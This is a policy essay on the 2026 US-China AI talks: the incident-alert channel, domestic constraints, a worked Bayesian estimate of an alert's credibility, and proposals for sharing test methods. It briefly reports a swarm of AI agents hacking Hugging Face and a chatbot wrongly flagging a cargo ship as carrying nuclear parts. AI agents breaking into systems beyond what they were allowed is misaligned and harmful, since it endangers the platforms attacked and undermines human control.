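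Accounts differ on what President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed about AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to start a new round of AI safety talks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. The second account fits better with the months of delay that followed.

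A near miss may have made the US–China talks more urgent. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst whose AI chatbot wrongly concluded that spring that a Chinese cargo ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off to support a boarding operation before a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. The story came out on 18 September, two days before American and Chinese officials met in New York. The commentary infers a connection from the dates, which is weak evidence, and neither government has confirmed one.

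Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during a round of trade talks in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

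Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Within a day, each government had published its own text announcing a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

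On 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the next summit, in Shenzhen. He said the dialogue would include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he instead told CNBC about an agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans. He called it one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

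The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI safety and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel.

| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
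| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next session, as announced in September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Human control, as described after Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI in general must remain under human control |
| Test methods | Bessent expected an exchange | No mention in the account of Shenzhen |

The dispute over names is harmless, but the difference over military AI could cause trouble because Washington may one day accuse Beijing of breaking a promise that Beijing never recorded. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The cheap-talk model predicts such vagueness between rivals, but the two governments can publish the same wording when they want to, as they did with their nuclear commitment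 in 2024.

It is unclear whether the November session took place. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article on the dialogue's next steps, still described the session as scheduled for that month.

### Nobody from the laboratories

All the officials known to have taken part deal with economics or trade. Besides Bessent and He, Huxiu names Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. In October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the reporter to the Chinese department in charge but didn't name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in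 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

Neither government has named CAISI or the Chinese testing bodies as participants, though they may be advising in private. The omission is odd because the talks are supposed to cover test methods. A Treasury official can hand over a document about testing, but probably can't say which of its methods failed in practice or spot a weak one in the document the other side sends back. American and Soviet diplomats brought in their weapons scientists to deal with this kind of problem in 1987.

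CAISI's dual role could therefore be useful in the talks, because its staff know how to test models and its mandate already includes dealing with foreign governments. Chinese officials would have reason to be wary of a body whose duties include promoting American dominance, but they are already negotiating with the Treasury, which isn't neutral either.

The two governments have announced no exchange of test results, methods or incident reports. No finding by a testing body is known to have changed either side's position. The talks therefore provide no evidence yet about whether Beijing would believe CAISI or Washington would believe Shanghai AI Laboratory.

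### What each side could accept at home

In Washington, the main pressure comes from security agencies and AI companies. On 8 September, three agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation "groundless". Trump's June executive order lets the NSA's director decide which American models count as sensitive, so the NSA could probably block an exchange of test results on those models.

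Distillation also creates a technical problem, because a full record of a test contains the model's answers, which a rival could use to train its own model. A few hundred answers would not help much, but a large archive of long agent tasks might. An American company that thinks a Chinese competitor has copied its model could reasonably object to Washington sharing more than the scores.

Washington has also kept computer chips out of the talks. Greer said export controls were not on the agenda in New York, according to Huxiu. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, with new restrictions on advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the disputes the summit left unsettled.

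Being strict on chips may make a safety agreement easier to defend at home, much as Obama's spending on nuclear weapons helped him win votes for New START. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and that human control of military AI had "nothing to do with competition". But chips are among the things Beijing most wants, so leaving them out gives it less reason to offer anything difficult in return.

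Trump limits what his negotiators can offer. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He can probably set up an incident channel without a vote in Congress, and it would require little of companies. A rule about what developers must do before releasing a model would be much harder for him to accept. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, thinks the dialogue should take up such pre-release requirements next.

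The roles on the Chinese side are less clear. Singer and colleagues write that the internet regulator and the science and industry ministries have shaped China's AI rules, and that the economic planning agency has recently become more important. The Commerce Ministry speaks for the trade consultations, and the Foreign Ministry for the country abroad. The party leadership can overrule all of them, so a quarrel between ministries probably would not stop an agreement that Xi wanted. It could still weaken the agreement in practice if an official who receives an urgent alert at night has no authority to answer it.

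According to Huxiu, Beijing's main reservation about the incident channel is who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. If Washington set the definition alone, it could report every misuse of a Chinese open-weight model as a Chinese incident. China therefore wants an equal say in setting the threshold. Huxiu is a weak source for a negotiating position, but the worry is plausible. Chinese companies have also become more cautious. In July, several declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress, which observers saw as part of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

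Beijing also has reasons to make a deal. An incident channel would fit the Politburo's call for risk warning and emergency response. China has also publicly asked for international rules on AI safety, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects these statements. Such statements are easy to make, but they would make it embarrassing for Beijing to refuse a modest proposal.

Placing the dialogue inside trade consultations lets negotiators from either country offer test data in return for lower tariffs, but a tariff dispute could also suspend the AI talks. The Group of Scientific Experts avoided this problem when the test-ban negotiations stopped in 1980 because it had its own mandate.

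### What an alert would be worth

In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

Suppose Chinese officials start out thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely. After an accident, Washington would send a prompt notice 90% of the time. After a deliberate attack, it would send a false notice claiming an accident 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a notice raises Beijing's confidence that the event was an accident to

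(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

That might be enough to delay retaliation, but a one-in-four chance of a deliberate attack is still alarming. False notices would be harder to write if they had to include server records that Chinese investigators could compare with their own. If Washington could write a false notice after only 5% of attacks, a notice would raise Beijing's confidence that there was no deliberate attack to about 95%.

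Once a channel exists, Beijing can also infer much more from Washington's silence. With the original numbers, Washington stays silent after 10% of accidents and 70% of attacks, so silence cuts Beijing's confidence that an incident was an accident from 50% to 12.5%. Governments that set up an alert system and then fail to use it could be worse off than if they had never built it.

The percentages are invented, but they help with a disagreement between two analysts whom Lim and Kok interviewed. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, argues that an alert system does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He is right if the notices contain evidence that the other side can check. Without such evidence, a notice's credibility still depends on how often the recipient thinks the sender would lie.

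Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two governments could easily set up an alert system but doubts that they would use it effectively. Two past crises support his doubt. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In both cases the line existed and China chose not to talk, perhaps because its leaders had not yet decided what to say.

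This suggests separating technical messages from political ones. An engineer can report that an agent is out of control and say which servers to block without apologising or assigning blame. Sun recommends agreeing in advance on contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Harjani also notes that the plan leaves out private companies. This is a serious gap because a developer will often know about an incident before its government does.

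### What rivals could safely share

Besides sharing incident notices, the two governments could exchange test methods and repeat each other's tests of open-weight models. All three options can work without either side revealing how to cause harm.

| What to share | What to include | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Time, type of system, whether it is still active, servers to block, whom to call | How the attack worked, details of customers |
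| Test methods | Definitions, scoring rules, mistakes that testers have made | Private test questions, ways of breaking safeguards |
| Repeat tests of open-weight models | Exact version, settings, every answer on harmless tasks | Tasks about weapons or cyberattacks |

Test methods are the easiest place to start, and Bessent has said he expects the two sides to exchange them. But each side might share only general advice it has already published. Reports of failures would be more useful. For example, the allied network's finding that automatic judges often disagree with human reviewers would help a Chinese laboratory as much as a British one, without helping attackers.

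Repeat tests would need more preparation. The testers would first confirm that they had identical copies of the model by comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the file. They would then agree on the tasks, the settings and how many times to run each task. Each laboratory would run the test on its own computers, and the two would exchange results at the same time so that neither could adjust its scores to match the other's.

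They would also need to decide beforehand how large a difference in scores would matter. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two laboratories that run each task once can get scores 14 percentage points apart by luck. If each laboratory made 800 attempts in total, chance differences would rarely exceed 5 points. A larger gap would suggest that the laboratories had set up the model or scored the answers differently, and they could compare their records to find the cause.

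American law complicates the choice of a Chinese partner. The US government has put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations, and some members of Congress have proposed limits on AI research with China. Singapore has already worked with the Academy on adversarial testing, according to Singer and colleagues, so Singapore could pass harmless tasks and results between the two sides. Shanghai AI Laboratory might be another candidate, although US security agencies would probably object to any state laboratory.

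Neither side would or should share model weights, results from unreleased closed models, or working methods for defeating safeguards. New software flaws that AI models discover are a harder case. Both countries would benefit from fixing a flaw in software they both use, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Reporting the flaw to the software's maintainer would help both countries without either sending the other instructions for an attack.

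According to Chow, former American officials also defend the talks on the grounds that discussing AI safety gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives Beijing a good reason to send diplomats who know very little. Iraq and Iran both accused inspectors of passing secrets to their enemies. An agreement that each side would learn the same things from the same harmless tests would be easier to defend in both capitals.

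George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that substance will come only after the two sides build trust. Small exchanges of checkable data might build that trust faster than further general talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could start by naming the people who will staff the incident channel, including at least one from each country who has tested a model.
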